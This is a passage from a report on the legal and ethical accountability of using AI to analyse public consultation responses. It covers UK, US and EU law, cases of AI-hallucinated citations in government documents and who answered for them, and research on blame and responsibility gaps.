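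The Consultation Institute, which trains public bodies in running consultations, takes a stricter view. Its *AI in consultation analysis* says that conscientious consideration has not taken place if an AI summary mischaracterised or omitted what people said. This seems too broad, since every summary of 10,000 responses omits something. The courts have intervened when the omitted point was important to the decision.

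Local Government Lawyer's *Decision to close 36 police stations in London lawful, Divisional Court rules* describes a 2018 case about a decision by the Mayor's Office for Policing and Crime to close 37 police stations. The judges heavily criticised the office's consultation and called its summary of the responses inadequate, but they upheld 36 of the closures. They quashed the closure of Wimbledon police station because the office had failed to consider a suggestion from a local branch of the Liberal Democrats to wait until it had evaluated the effect of new technology. According to the claimant's solicitors, the court accepted that people could have made the same point about other stations, but it had no evidence that anyone did.

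In *West Dulwich Action Group v London Borough of Lambeth* (2025), the High Court considered a scheme to limit through-traffic in part of south London. According to Local Government Lawyer, a residents' group gave council officers a 53-page presentation, which they agreed to circulate. They did, but not to anyone who wrote the report on which the council based its decision, and the report did not mention the presentation. The presentation contained new information, including accident data for nearby roads, and the judge held that failing to consider it was unreasonable and therefore unlawful. The group's complaints about the general fairness of the process failed because a claimant making such a complaint must show that something went "clearly and radically wrong with the process as a whole".

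In both cases, a single submission was enough to make a decision unlawful. Consult and CAT are better at showing which points are common than at finding a single important submission. A tool could have a very good F1 score and still miss the one submission that matters in court. CAT's list of rare but important points therefore matters more legally than its percentages, but it is also the part of its output that officials find hardest to check.

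Holding the information somewhere in the department is also not enough. In a 2005 case about herbal medicines, the Court of Appeal held that the law does not automatically treat a minister who decides personally as knowing what officials know. A comment that a tool has labelled correctly but that appears only in a searchable dashboard is in much the same position as the Lambeth presentation.

Courts are more willing to accept that a minister considered material that did reach them. The transport secretary's papers had 15 annexes, and the judge was willing to assume that the secretary knew about a change to the policy because the papers mentioned it. An objection in an annex may therefore count as considered even if the minister barely glanced at it. This gives officials a strong legal reason to attach a full list of minority points to a short AI summary, although a long annex does little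 to ensure that the minister thinks about those points.

### Officials, software and delegation

Statutes often give powers to "the Secretary of State", but officials make most of the decisions. The courts allow this under the Carltona doctrine, which treats an official's decision as the minister's own in law. The doctrine comes from a 1943 case about the wartime requisitioning of a factory. The court reasoned that ministers could not do all the work themselves, and that they answer to Parliament for what their officials do. A minister who gave an important decision to someone too junior to make it competently would have to answer for that too.

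Lord Sales, a Justice of the UK Supreme Court, warned government lawyers in his lecture *AI and Public Law* (2025) against assuming that a minister's implied power to act through officials extends to an automated system. Even an express power to delegate to a person may not extend that far, because Parliament will usually not have had automation in mind. Councils face a similar difficulty because their general power to delegate covers committees, officers and other councils, but not language models.

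The reasons behind Carltona give some support to extending it to software. The volume of government work is a good argument for using software, and a minister could answer to Parliament for choosing a poor tool, just as for choosing an official who was too junior. But if a model made the decision, the minister may have nobody to question about it before answering to Parliament.

The legal power to use AI is usually not a problem in consultation analysis, because a minister or council still makes the final decision. Sales considers that this power may not be a significant issue when AI assists an active human decision-maker. It becomes one when people supervise the system as a whole but take no part in individual cases.

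A human who is formally the decision-maker can still let an adviser or an AI system decide in practice. Courts have long allowed ministers to take advice but not to let the adviser dictate the result, and they have treated a minister who merely rubber-stamped advice as having abdicated the power. Sales suggests that using automation could be lawful if the decision-maker can show meaningful oversight, the authority and competence to change the decision, and consideration of all the relevant data. These conditions are close to those of control and knowledge that Sterz and colleagues proposed. Considering all the relevant data would be very demanding if it meant reading every consultation response, but the consultation cases do not require that.

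The lecture also lists what a court should expect the human to have considered, including how accurately the system performs in live use and the importance of factors it does not take into account. This suggests that officials using a consultation tool should know how well it worked on their own consultation. A good evaluation result from another department would be weaker evidence, particularly given how much Consult's scores varied between questions.

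A related rule forbids decision-makers to "fetter" their discretion, which means applying a policy so rigidly that they refuse to consider exceptions. Pinsent Masons gives the example of a decision-maker who could choose among many outcomes but only answers yes or no to an algorithm's recommendation. A department would take a similar risk if it passed on only the themes that more than 5% of respondents had raised, whatever the other themes contained. In the transit case, that threshold would exclude the neighbourhood's concern even if the tool had identified it perfectly.

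### Reasons and records

UK public bodies have no general duty to give reasons for their decisions, although statute or fairness may require them to do so in particular cases. In the *Transport Action Network* case, the statute required the government to give reasons for its policy, but not for rejecting each point that people had made about it. People who respond to a consultation may therefore never learn why their argument failed, or whether anyone noticed it.

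Even so, a department taken to court will need evidence that it considered the important points. Judges distrust reasons first given after a legal challenge begins, because officials may have shaped them, even in good faith, to answer it. Sales thinks courts could in principle be somewhat more flexible with automated systems, which often cannot give reasons immediately. But he advises courts to be careful when the official accountable for the system cannot explain its result.

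This makes records from the time especially valuable. If an official asked a language model months later why it had put the residents' comments under "community impact", it would generate a new answer, which would be poor evidence of what had happened. The comments in which CAT's users justify each theme are much better evidence, because a person wrote them before the decision and can be asked about them.

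### The equality duty

Section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 sets out the public sector equality duty. When public bodies do their work, they must give "due regard" to ending discrimination and promoting equal opportunities. The duty protects people with characteristics such as race, disability, age and sex. It applies whatever people say in a consultation, so the transport department should have considered how its new routes would affect an immigrant neighbourhood even if none of the 200 residents had written in.

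The duty also applies to the choice of tool. Sales's 2025 lecture, *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance*, discusses the leading case, *Bridges*, in which a civil liberties campaigner challenged South Wales Police's trial of live facial recognition. The lower court saw no evidence that the software was discriminatory and concluded that the police had no more to do. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held instead that the police had to take positive steps to find out whether the software had an unacceptable bias, by checking it themselves or having it independently verified. It also held that the police still had this duty even though the manufacturer had kept details of the software confidential.

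A department that uses AI to sort responses should therefore find out whether the AI works less well for some groups, such as people who write in a second language. The Department for Transport and the Incubator for AI have both tested for this. The Incubator's data on disabled respondents to the benefits consultation would probably help a department in court. The Department for Transport's test was much smaller, so a judge might reasonably ask whether it could have detected a problem that affected older people.

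Some public bodies also use AI to draft the equality assessment itself, which the Consultation Institute regards as a further risk. If nobody notices errors in the draft, the decision-maker may not have had due regard to equality, even though an assessment exists. This is a fair concern because the courts look at the substance of the decision-maker's consideration, and the document is only evidence of it.

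### Would losing the objection be unlawful?

Suppose the minister approved the transit plan after reading a summary that mentioned only "community impact". A court would first ask whether the residents' point was so important that no reasonable minister would have decided without considering it. The residents' case would be stronger because they stood to lose an existing bus service, and under *Moseley* fairness tends to demand more when an authority may take away something people already have. Their case would also be stronger if their comments had predicted a particular harm that the department could have avoided by changing the route. Their small share of respondents, only 2%, would matter much less.

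The court would then ask whether the minister had learned of the point another way. If the minister's papers included an equality assessment that described the loss of the bus, the decision would probably survive a poor summary. It would probably also survive if the 200 comments had expressed only general unease, since "community impact" would then be a fair description of them. The decision would be most vulnerable if the comments explained why the neighbourhood depended on a particular route, nothing in the minister's papers mentioned this, and nobody had assessed the effect on residents.

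The claim would be against the Secretary of State, and the court would rule on the decision, not on how carefully the official checked the summary. An official who conscientiously read 120 responses but happened to miss the relevant point would leave the minister as uninformed as one who read none. If the summary turned out to be fair, signing it without looking would do no legal harm. The department may have to deal separately with whether the official deserves blame.

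Even a successful claim might not bring the bus back. The court could quash only the part of the plan that affected the neighbourhood, as it did with Wimbledon police station, or it could only declare that the department had acted unlawfully. In *Moseley*, Lord Wilson thought it disproportionate to order a new consultation on a scheme that would by then have been running for two years. Courts in England and Wales must normally refuse a remedy if it is highly likely that the outcome would have been much the same without the error, so the department could argue that the minister would have approved the plan anyway.

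### Proving what the tool did

The residents in the transit case learned of the harm a year after the decision, but claimants must apply for judicial review promptly, and at most three months after the grounds for the claim arose, unless the court extends the time. Sales argues that courts should be more willing to extend the time in challenges to automated decisions, because outsiders may need longer to discover how a system works. The same argument would help people whose objection was lost when a tool processed it.

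The residents would also need evidence. Judicial review normally relies on written statements, with no cross-examination and no order to disclose documents. Instead, the public body has a duty of candour, which requires it to explain the relevant facts fully, even those that harm its case. Sales suggests that in challenges to automated systems this duty should apply before a claim begins, because claimants may otherwise be unable to show an arguable case. He also expects courts to need more expert evidence, and perhaps to hear experts in person, which would make claims slower and more expensive.

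Candour helps only if the department knows what happened. If it kept no record of the prompts, the model version or the lists of themes before officials edited them, it could honestly say that it does not know where the objection was lost. Lord Sales, a judge, has proposed that courts should then place the burden of explanation on the authority. He went further in *Judicial Review Methodology in the Automated State* (Sales, 2024), suggesting that if an authority cannot explain how its system works, courts may have to presume that the decision was unlawful and require an official to make it again. He made these suggestions in lectures, so they do not bind any court.

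Consultations are in one respect easier to examine than most automated decisions. A court can check a consultation summary by comparing it with the original responses. It can see that the minister never received the neighbourhood's concern without knowing why the model dropped it. By contrast, a court may be unable to check an algorithm's prediction that someone will commit fraud without understanding the algorithm. Obtaining and searching the consultation responses is harder, though campaigners can now use AI to search them, and freedom of information requests may help them get access. Lewin and Clapp list a 2026 tribunal case involving the Department for Work and Pensions, and note that the tribunal recognised a strong public interest in disclosure.

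Several departments already share Consult, so a flaw in it could affect many consultations at once. The court that hears judicial review claims has no formal process for examining cases together on the basis that they involve the same algorithm. Sales suggests using pilot cases or group litigation, and giving authorities time to repair a system that generally works well. That would limit disruption, but someone would still have to decide which earlier decisions to reconsider.

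### Answering comments in the United States

US federal agencies have a more explicit duty to respond. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency that wants to make a rule must usually publish a proposal, let people comment, consider what they submit, and explain the basis and purpose of the final rule. Courts have interpreted this as a duty to consider and answer all significant comments, and the Supreme Court restated that duty in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015). A significant comment raises a relevant point that, if correct, could require the agency to change the rule. Agencies need not answer purely speculative comments, and they can answer similar comments together.

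In *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), the Supreme Court suspended enforcement of a plan to reduce air pollution that crosses state borders because it thought the agency had probably failed to give a reasoned answer to one objection. Commenters had asked whether the plan's limits would still make sense if some states dropped out. The suspension applied only to the challengers, while the litigation continued. Four of the nine justices dissented, arguing among other things that nobody had raised the objection clearly enough during the comment period.

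A lost objection would therefore be more dangerous for a US agency than for a UK department, and also easier to find. If the transit plan were a federal rule, the residents could search the published explanation for a reply to their comments. They would see that it was missing when the rule came out, and would not have to wait for the buses to stop. (The Act does not cover a city's own transit plan, which would come under state and local law.)

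The Act does not explicitly require a person to read every comment, and agencies have used software to group identical ones for years. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises on agency procedure, recommended in 2021 that agencies consider such software. Language models can do much more of the work of rulemaking. The Washington Post reported in July 2025 that the Department of Government Efficiency had built an AI tool to find regulations to abolish, and that the housing department had used it to review more than 1,000 sections of its rules. In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini.

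AI drafting creates a particular risk under US law because courts judge a rule on the reasons the agency gave when it made the rule. When an official approves an AI-drafted reply to a public comment, that reply becomes the agency's own. If the reply misreads the comment, the agency's lawyers cannot replace it with a better argument in court. And if a model drafts both the rule and the replies, the official's review may be the only time a person considers whether a commenter's objection is right.

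### EU rules on automated decisions and high-risk systems

Two European provisions on human involvement in AI often come up in this context, but neither covers ordinary consultation analysis. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent.

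Article 22 can still apply to a system when a person makes the final decision. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score could itself be a decision if lenders drew strongly on it. Consultation tools fall outside the article because they do not usually make decisions about the people who respond. A tool that puts someone's comment under the wrong theme misrepresents them, but this does not affect their legal position and is hardly comparable to refusing them a loan.

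Software might automatically bar a participant from an online discussion or reject an applicant for a paid place in a mini-public. It is arguable whether either decision would affect the person significantly enough to fall under the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions. The rest of the GDPR applies regardless whenever responses contain personal data, and free-text answers often reveal people's health or political opinions.

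The UK has replaced its version of Article 22 with looser rules, which came into force in February 2026. As Sales explains, the general prohibition now covers only sensitive categories of data, such as medical records. Organisations can make other significant decisions automatically if they tell the people affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These rules also concern decisions about individuals, so they give the 200 residents no right to have a person reconsider how the tool summarised their comments.

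Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limitations, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together, the two articles legally require much of what researchers mean by control and knowledge.

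The human oversight requirements in Article 14 of the EU AI Act apply only to high-risk systems, and the Act's list of high-risk uses does not include analysing consultation responses. The list covers areas such as recruitment, migration and access to public benefits. The nearest entry covers systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote in one. A consultation is not an election or referendum, and a tool that sorts the responses is not intended to influence anyone's vote. A commissioning body could still voluntarily adopt Article 14 as a standard.

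Under the Act's original timetable, Article 14 would apply to the uses on this list from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to December 2027 at the latest, so organisations with a high-risk system need to check the date in the current text.

Article 50 is less well known but more relevant to consultation reports. If an organisation publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest, it must disclose that AI generated the text. Under the original Act, this duty also applied from 2 August 2026. The duty does not apply if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. An official's sign-off on an AI summary could therefore remove the duty to tell readers that AI wrote it, and the article does not specify how thorough the review must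 be.

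## Who answered when AI errors reached public documents

AI errors in several official documents since 2025 have led to parliamentary hearings, suspensions, a refund and a police chief's retirement. Most were false references. A language model can generate a convincing citation to a work that does not exist, an error called a hallucination. The cases differ in who produced the error, who approved the document, who found the problem, who demanded an explanation and who bore the consequences.

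### South Africa's draft AI policy

South Africa's Department of Communications and Digital Technologies drafted a national policy on AI, and Cabinet approved it for public comment at meetings on 25 March and 1 April 2026. The department published the draft on 10 April and gave the public until 10 June to respond. At least six of the 67 references in the 86-page draft were to works that did not exist.

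People outside government noticed the false references within about two weeks. One was Tyronne McCrindle, who runs Article One, an organisation that promotes public participation in government. In *AI policy debacle shows dangers of technology used without public oversight*, McCrindle describes asking the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, for more time to comment on the draft. McCrindle then heard that someone had found a fictitious journal in the reference list, checked the list and found six sources that seemed fabricated. When the minister's office would not commit to an extension, McCrindle wrote back about the false sources and argued that the public now needed extra time to check the whole document. ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026) credits the discovery to the news outlet News24, which reported the false references at about the same time.

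Malatsi withdrew the draft on 26 April and from the start put most of the blame on people below him. SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), a report from the government's news agency, quotes his first explanation, that someone had probably included AI-generated citations without checking them. He said this proved the need for "vigilant human oversight" of AI, and promised consequences for the people responsible for drafting and quality assurance. EWN's *Malatsi says there’ll be consequences for those responsible* reports a radio interview in which he conceded that vigilance had been "insufficient" but also spoke of "a feeling of being misled".

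Two days after the withdrawal, the African National Congress (ANC), the largest party in Parliament, held Malatsi responsible, condemning the "institutional embarrassment caused by the Minister" (ANC, 2026). The ANC had a political reason to blame him, because he belongs to the Democratic Alliance, its coalition partner but also its main rival. ANC ministers sit in the Cabinet that had approved the draft.

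The first people to face formal consequences were two officials, whom the department did not name. Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, the department's director-general and most senior official, placed them on precautionary suspension, according to the technology news site TechCentral.

### What the department told Parliament

The parliamentary committee that oversees the department held a hearing on 26 May. The Parliament of South Africa (2026) invited the department in its meeting notice "to account" for the withdrawal, its plans for a new policy and any discipline of staff. Mzekandaba (2026) reports in *Malatsi asks to appear before Parliament* that the minister had asked to explain himself once the internal investigation was complete. The investigation was still under way when he appeared, so the department could decline to answer some of the most important questions.

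One of these was where the references came from. Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references* gives the fullest account of the hearing. Jordan-Dyani said the suspended officials had acknowledged using ChatGPT to edit the draft, which they had not disclosed at the time. She traced the references to a document from Chile, which officials had translated from Spanish and used as background material. The committee's chair, Khusela Sangoni, asked whether the fictitious references had passed from that document into South Africa's policy. Jordan-Dyani would not confirm this while the investigation continued.

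What the officials did wrong depends on where the false references came from. The Chilean document may already have contained them, in which case ChatGPT's editing may have had nothing to do with them and the mistake was to copy citations without looking them up. ChatGPT may instead have invented them during translation or editing. In either case, nobody in the department looked them up.

Malatsi stressed to the committee that nothing in the drafts had indicated that anyone had used AI or that some references were unverified. Disclosure would have given reviewers more reason to doubt the references, but its absence is a weak excuse for not checking them. A reference to a nonexistent article is wrong whether a model or an official wrote it, and a reviewer can discover this without knowing which.

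ANC member Shaik Imraan Subrathie asked whether any human had overseen the AI. ITWeb quotes Malatsi's reply that "we did not individually go through the verification of each reference". He described this as an oversight on his part. He returned to the point in September. *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'* (Whitehead, 2026) takes its headline from his explanation, and *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* (Schutters, 2026) quotes him as saying that his side had been "very, very robust" in its feedback from the first draft.

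These statements are compatible. The minister's office may have debated the policy carefully and assumed that someone else had checked the sources. Few people would expect a minister to look up journal articles. But the department, the minister and Cabinet all approved the policy without a basic check, and each could reasonably have thought that there had been one. Malatsi admitted to the committee that the department had no system for verifying AI-assisted work when staff did not disclose their use of AI.

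Checking all 67 references at five minutes each would have taken less than six hours. If six of them are false, a random sample of 20 has an 89% chance of including at least one false one. It seems that nobody had been told to check the references, which is a different failure from a reviewer missing an error because of automation bias or time pressure.

Committee members doubted that two officials could account for a failure that had passed through several stages of drafting, review and approval, and they worried that the department was using them as scapegoats. Malatsi accepted that the department had "a systems challenge and equally a people challenge". Jordan-Dyani denied any scapegoating and said that suspension was not a finding of guilt. The members were also unhappy that the department's presentation was short and dealt more with remedies than with what had happened.

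Malatsi and the department said they took full responsibility, according to ITWeb. In practice, the minister explained himself in public, withdrew the draft and arranged for a new one. He was still in office in September. The two officials had lost their normal working lives before anyone published a finding about what they did.

The main remedy was an unpaid panel of seven outside experts, chaired by Benjamin Rosman of the University of the Witwatersrand. The panel challenges the policy's positions and checks its evidence and references, but the department still writes the text. When committee members asked whether this meant that government lacked the capability to lead policy on AI, Malatsi replied, "The truth of the matter is we don't [have it]." His answer raises a difficulty for any promise of expert review, because a department without the expertise to write a policy may also lack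 the expertise to check a draft that a language model has improved.

### The redraft slips to 2027

The formal steps to end the consultation came after the announcement that it would end. Cabinet approved the withdrawal on 5 June (SAnews, *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy*, 2026), and the official notice followed on 12 June, two days after the original deadline for comments. The department was still investigating then, although it had told the committee that disciplinary hearings would begin within weeks and that it meant to finish within 60 days.

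In May the department planned to send a new draft to Cabinet by November 2026 and publish it for comment in January 2027. By the autumn that timetable had slipped, with the redraft due before Cabinet by March 2027 and public comment only after that, according to van Rooyen (2026) in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*. Whitehead (2026) adds in *South Africans Won’t See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says* that the public will not see the text until Cabinet approves it for comment.

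The delay is a consequence too, and it falls mainly on people who did nothing wrong. Article One had asked for a longer consultation, and ended up with no draft to comment on for at least 11 months after the first one appeared. Anyone who had already prepared a detailed response may have to start again. (Malatsi himself had warned that a long gap without a policy would be harmful.)

The delay also made further scrutiny harder. TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026) reports that, at a committee meeting in November, the officials rewriting the policy said they had no mandate to brief members on it. The committee still had the right to ask questions, but the officials could not or would not answer. Naming a responsible official achieves little if that official is not authorised to explain the work.

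### South Africa's immigration white paper

Days after the AI policy's withdrawal, journalists found the same problem, but much worse, in a revised white paper on citizenship, immigration and refugees that Cabinet had also approved. Bettencourt, in *Home affairs chops bosses for fake AI policy research*, reports that News24 found that 102 of its 148 references were fake. Anyone who checked three references at random would have had a 97% chance of finding at least one fake.

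The Department of Home Affairs suspended a director who had helped draft the paper and a chief director, a senior manager who supervised the work in the unit responsible for it. TechCentral reports that the department also hired two independent law firms, one to manage the disciplinary process and the other to review every policy document the department had produced since 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT.

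This second review was the more useful response. A minister cannot learn whether there are other bad documents by suspending the people behind one, and an internal team would have been checking its own department's work. The review is probably a good way to find false references. It is less likely to find a model's unfair summary of a real study, because a checker would have to read the study to notice.

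### Deloitte's reports for governments

When a government buys a report from a consultancy, it can claim its money back. Australia's employment department paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the computer system that penalises people on unemployment benefits when they miss their obligations. The report, which the department published in July 2025, cited works that did not exist and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed the nonexistent works, and the Australian Financial Review reported the story.

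Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee and issued a corrected version disclosing that the firm had used a language model. A spokesperson for the department told Cyber Daily that some footnotes and references had been wrong, but that the substance of the review stood and its recommendations had not changed.

This reassurance depends on the rest of the evidence in the report. If the recommendations rested on interviews and an examination of the system, removing some false citations might not affect them. But if a report's conclusions stay the same after its supporting references are removed, a reader may question whether the conclusions ever relied on those references. The department was also poorly placed to judge this, since it had accepted and published the report without finding the errors.

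The refund compensated the department as a customer but did nothing for people on benefits, who had the greatest interest in a sound review and no contract with Deloitte. It also did not settle whether anyone in the department should have checked the work. A government that buys research from a supplier still has to explain to parliament why it relied on the research.

A similar case in Canada came to light a few months later. The province of Newfoundland and Labrador had paid Deloitte almost C$1.6 million for a plan to address health care staff shortages, and released the plan in May 2025. In November a local news site, The Independent, reported that it contained at least four false citations, some of which named real researchers as authors of papers they had never written. Deloitte Canada stood by its recommendations and said it had used AI only selectively, to support a small number of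 citations.

By then the government that commissioned the plan had lost an election. The new ministers had to answer questions about a document their opponents had bought, and the former ministers no longer ran a department that could be asked to explain it. Political accountability works best when errors come to light quickly, and a plan that guides hiring for ten years can easily remain in use after the people who approved it have left office.

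### West Midlands Police and the match that never happened

In October 2025, a safety advisory group led by Birmingham City Council decided that supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv should not attend a match at Aston Villa the following month. The group relied on advice from West Midlands Police, whose intelligence referred to an earlier match between Maccabi and the London club West Ham that had never taken place.

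The House of Commons Home Affairs Committee questioned the chief constable, Craig Guildford, about the evidence behind the decision, which was already controversial. He told the committee that the force had not used AI and that the false match had come from a web search. In a letter dated 12 January 2026, he corrected this and apologised. He had since learned that the match came from Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant.

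The head of the organisation gave Parliament a wrong explanation because he did not know how his staff had produced the document. Any leader who answers for AI-assisted work runs this risk. When a committee questions a chief constable, who then questions an analyst, the committee can learn the truth only if someone recorded which tool they used, or remembers and admits it.

Two days after the letter, the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, told the Commons that she had lost confidence in Guildford. A review she had received from Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, identified several inaccuracies in the force's evidence. Cooke concluded that the police had looked for information to support the decision they wanted and had overstated the threat from the Israeli supporters. Mahmood could not dismiss a chief constable, as that power belonged to the local police and crime commissioner.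 Guildford retired on 16 January.

The false match supplied by Copilot was one of several faults that led to him losing his job, and he had also given MPs incorrect information about it. People showed poor judgement in using the match. A force that wanted to justify a ban was less likely to question evidence that supported one, whatever its source.

### Who found the errors and who paid for them

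| Document | Who had approved or accepted it | Who exposed the error | Main known consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa's AI policy | Department, minister and Cabinet | A civic group and journalists | Two officials suspended, draft withdrawn |
| South Africa's immigration white paper | Department and Cabinet | Journalists | Two senior officials suspended, past documents under review |
| Deloitte's report for Australia | Deloitte and the employment department | An academic | Part of the fee repaid, report corrected |
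| Deloitte's plan for Newfoundland and Labrador | Deloitte and the provincial government | Journalists | Damage to Deloitte's reputation |
| West Midlands Police's intelligence | The police force | Scrutiny by MPs and the press | Chief constable retired, partly over other failings |

Outsiders exposed the error in all five cases, which shows that several layers of approval can fail together. The cases don't prove that internal review rarely works, because errors caught before publication don't become scandals. Cabinet's approval gave the South African drafts more authority but apparently involved no checking. It may even have made errors more likely to get through, if lower-level officials thought ministers would catch anything serious.

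The consequences depended more on the forum than on who was most at fault. A department can suspend its staff quickly under its own rules, as happened in South Africa, and a customer can demand a refund, as Australia did. Parliaments could question ministers and police chiefs in public but could not dismiss them. The ministers who had approved the South African documents faced embarrassment and hostile questions, while officials faced discipline. The companies that made the AI tools do not seem to have answered to any forum, perhaps because staff had used general-purpose products without their employers' knowledge or without checking the output.

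Members of a regulated profession are held to account more directly. ABA Journal's *2 DOJ lawyers face potential discipline over AI use* (2026) reports that the US Justice Department's internal ethics watchdog has referred two department lawyers to the bar for possible discipline over their use of AI at work. A bar can judge a lawyer's conduct against a known standard and take away their licence. Policy analysts and facilitators generally have neither a licence nor a body that decides what a competent check of an AI summary involves.

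The cases also give a misleading picture of how often AI errors reach public documents and what kinds of errors they are. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) collects five cases from governments, in which false references feature heavily. False references are unusually easy to expose because a reader can check them with only the published document and a search engine, usually within minutes, and nobody can defend them as a matter of interpretation.

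A skewed consultation summary has none of these features. To show that the summary in the transit case was unfair, a journalist would have to obtain all the comments, find the ones about the neighbourhood, and argue that their point deserved a separate mention. The department could reply that all summaries leave things out. The number of scandals is therefore very weak evidence of how common such errors are.

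False references may also become rarer as models get better at finding and citing real sources. That would be an improvement, but it would also remove the clue that led McCrindle and others to look harder at the rest of a document.

### Whom the public blames

Experiments on blame suggest how people might judge an official who relied on AI, although most use settings other than policy work. In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, Gabriel Lima, Nina Grgić-Hlača and Meeyoung Cha (2021) ran two experiments with 200 people each. Participants read about bail decisions that a person or an AI system had either made or advised on. They blamed the AI about as much as a person doing the same task, and regarded both as causes of the outcome. But they assigned humans more of the kinds of responsibility that concern present and future duties, such as responsibility for the task. They expected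 both humans and AI systems to justify their decisions.

The public may therefore want an explanation from the AI tool as well as from the official, although only the official can face consequences. The results also suggest that a minister who blames the software might persuade some people, because participants did not treat the AI as just a tool.

Till Feier, Jan Gogoll and Matthias Uhl (2022) found more direct evidence of this in *Hiding Behind Machines*. In their laboratory experiment, decision-makers could avoid punishment more easily by delegating a decision to a machine than to another person. If voters react the same way, a leader has a selfish reason to prefer a tool to a staff member who performs equally well. However, the result may not apply to an official who signs an AI summary, because that official has formally kept the decision.

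When a person and a machine share control, people may blame the person more. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people about fatal accidents involving cars that a human and a computer controlled together. If only one had made an error, participants blamed that one more. If both had, they put less of the blame on the computer. A reviewer who approves a wrong summary is in a roughly similar position, having failed to correct the tool's mistake. But unlike a driver, who can see the pedestrian, the reviewer may have had no practical way to see the missing objection.

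Blame can also affect how reviewers treat the tool's advice. Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer gave each of 2,000 US adults one of four stories about a doctor whose treatment harmed a patient (*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, 2021). An AI had recommended either standard or unusual care, and the doctor had either followed or rejected the recommendation. Participants judged doctors who followed a recommendation for standard care less harshly than those who rejected it, but rejecting a recommendation for unusual care did not similarly protect doctors.

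A preference for standard care probably explains part of the first result, since a doctor who rejected a standard recommendation also departed from normal practice. The second result is more troubling for human review. A doctor who overrode an unusual recommendation used independent judgement and kept to normal practice, but got little credit for it once the patient was harmed. An official who expects similar treatment has little to gain from overriding a tool.

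These experiments used short stories or artificial tasks, and all predate the spread of language models in government offices. They did not test how people would judge an official who read a good sample of responses and still missed something, compared with one who signed without looking. That comparison matters more for consultations, because the public will usually see the same signature in both cases.

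## How to divide responsibility between people, institutions and tools

When a summary turns out to be wrong, the person who signed it is the easiest to identify. But blaming them may be unfair, and if nobody else can fairly be blamed either, there is a responsibility gap. If such gaps occur in consultations, a government can't always keep a promise that a human expert will remain responsible.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

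Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer is responsible if it does not work as described, and the operator is responsible for how they use it. Matthias argued that this division fails for machines that learn from experience, such as a lift that adjusts to the traffic in its building, because neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what the machine will do. Society must then either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they cause.

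Consultation tools are unpredictable for a slightly different reason. The language model inside them does not usually learn while it sorts responses, but nobody can tell from its instructions how it will group a particular comment. Applied to the people who review its output, the argument runs as follows:

1. It is fair to blame someone for a harm only if they had enough control to prevent it, and knew or could have known enough to do so.
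2. People who review AI outputs often have too little control or too little knowledge.
3. Nobody can meaningfully blame or punish a tool.
4. Therefore, when an AI output causes harm, there may be nobody whom it is fair to blame.

The evidence on automation bias, time pressure and omissions supports the second premise well. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, adds that a person can remain responsible for a decision while the system changes what they pay attention to and how confident they feel.

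However, the reviewer's limits alone do not establish a responsibility gap. Someone else may have had the control and knowledge that the reviewer lacked, such as the engineer who built the tool or the manager who allowed an hour for checking it. Establishing a gap requires showing that everyone involved lacked that control and knowledge.

### The problem of many hands

Responsibility can be hard to assign even when no machine is involved. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), Dennis Thompson explained that so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. He called this the problem of many hands.

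Many people were involved in the transit case, from the supplier's engineers to the minister. Each did something fairly ordinary, and perhaps no single choice alone would have caused the residents' objection to be lost.

Thompson rejected two quick solutions. The first is to hold the person at the top responsible for everything. Thompson thought that leaders who "take full responsibility" often perform a ritual that does them little harm and discourages further questions. (South Africa's communications minister took full responsibility for the false references and was still in office months later.) The second is to blame the whole group, which ignores how much each person did to cause the harm.

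Like Bovens, Thompson preferred to judge officials individually, by what they helped to cause and what they knew or should have known. This approach rules out many common excuses. An official who signs a bad summary is still responsible even if a colleague would have signed it instead, and not knowing it was bad is no excuse if they should have found out.

This weakens the second premise. If the official received only the summary and an hour's notice, they had little control over what the summary contained, but they could still have refused to sign, or written beside their name that they had not seen the responses. If they signed without comment, it seems fair to blame them for giving a false assurance, though not for losing the objection. Refusing may have bad consequences for a junior official, who should be blamed less if it would.

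AI also makes the problem of many hands harder in a way Thompson did not have to consider. In *Beyond Individual Accountability*, Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2024) argues that individual accountability is essential, partly because it separates blameworthy mistakes from bad luck. But he also argues that the fault may lie in what a system does in aggregate and not in any one decision. For example, a tool might leave out a few points made by small groups in each of dozens of consultations. No single summary would look especially bad, and each official would see only the summaries they had signed, so only someone who compared summaries across consultations would notice the pattern.

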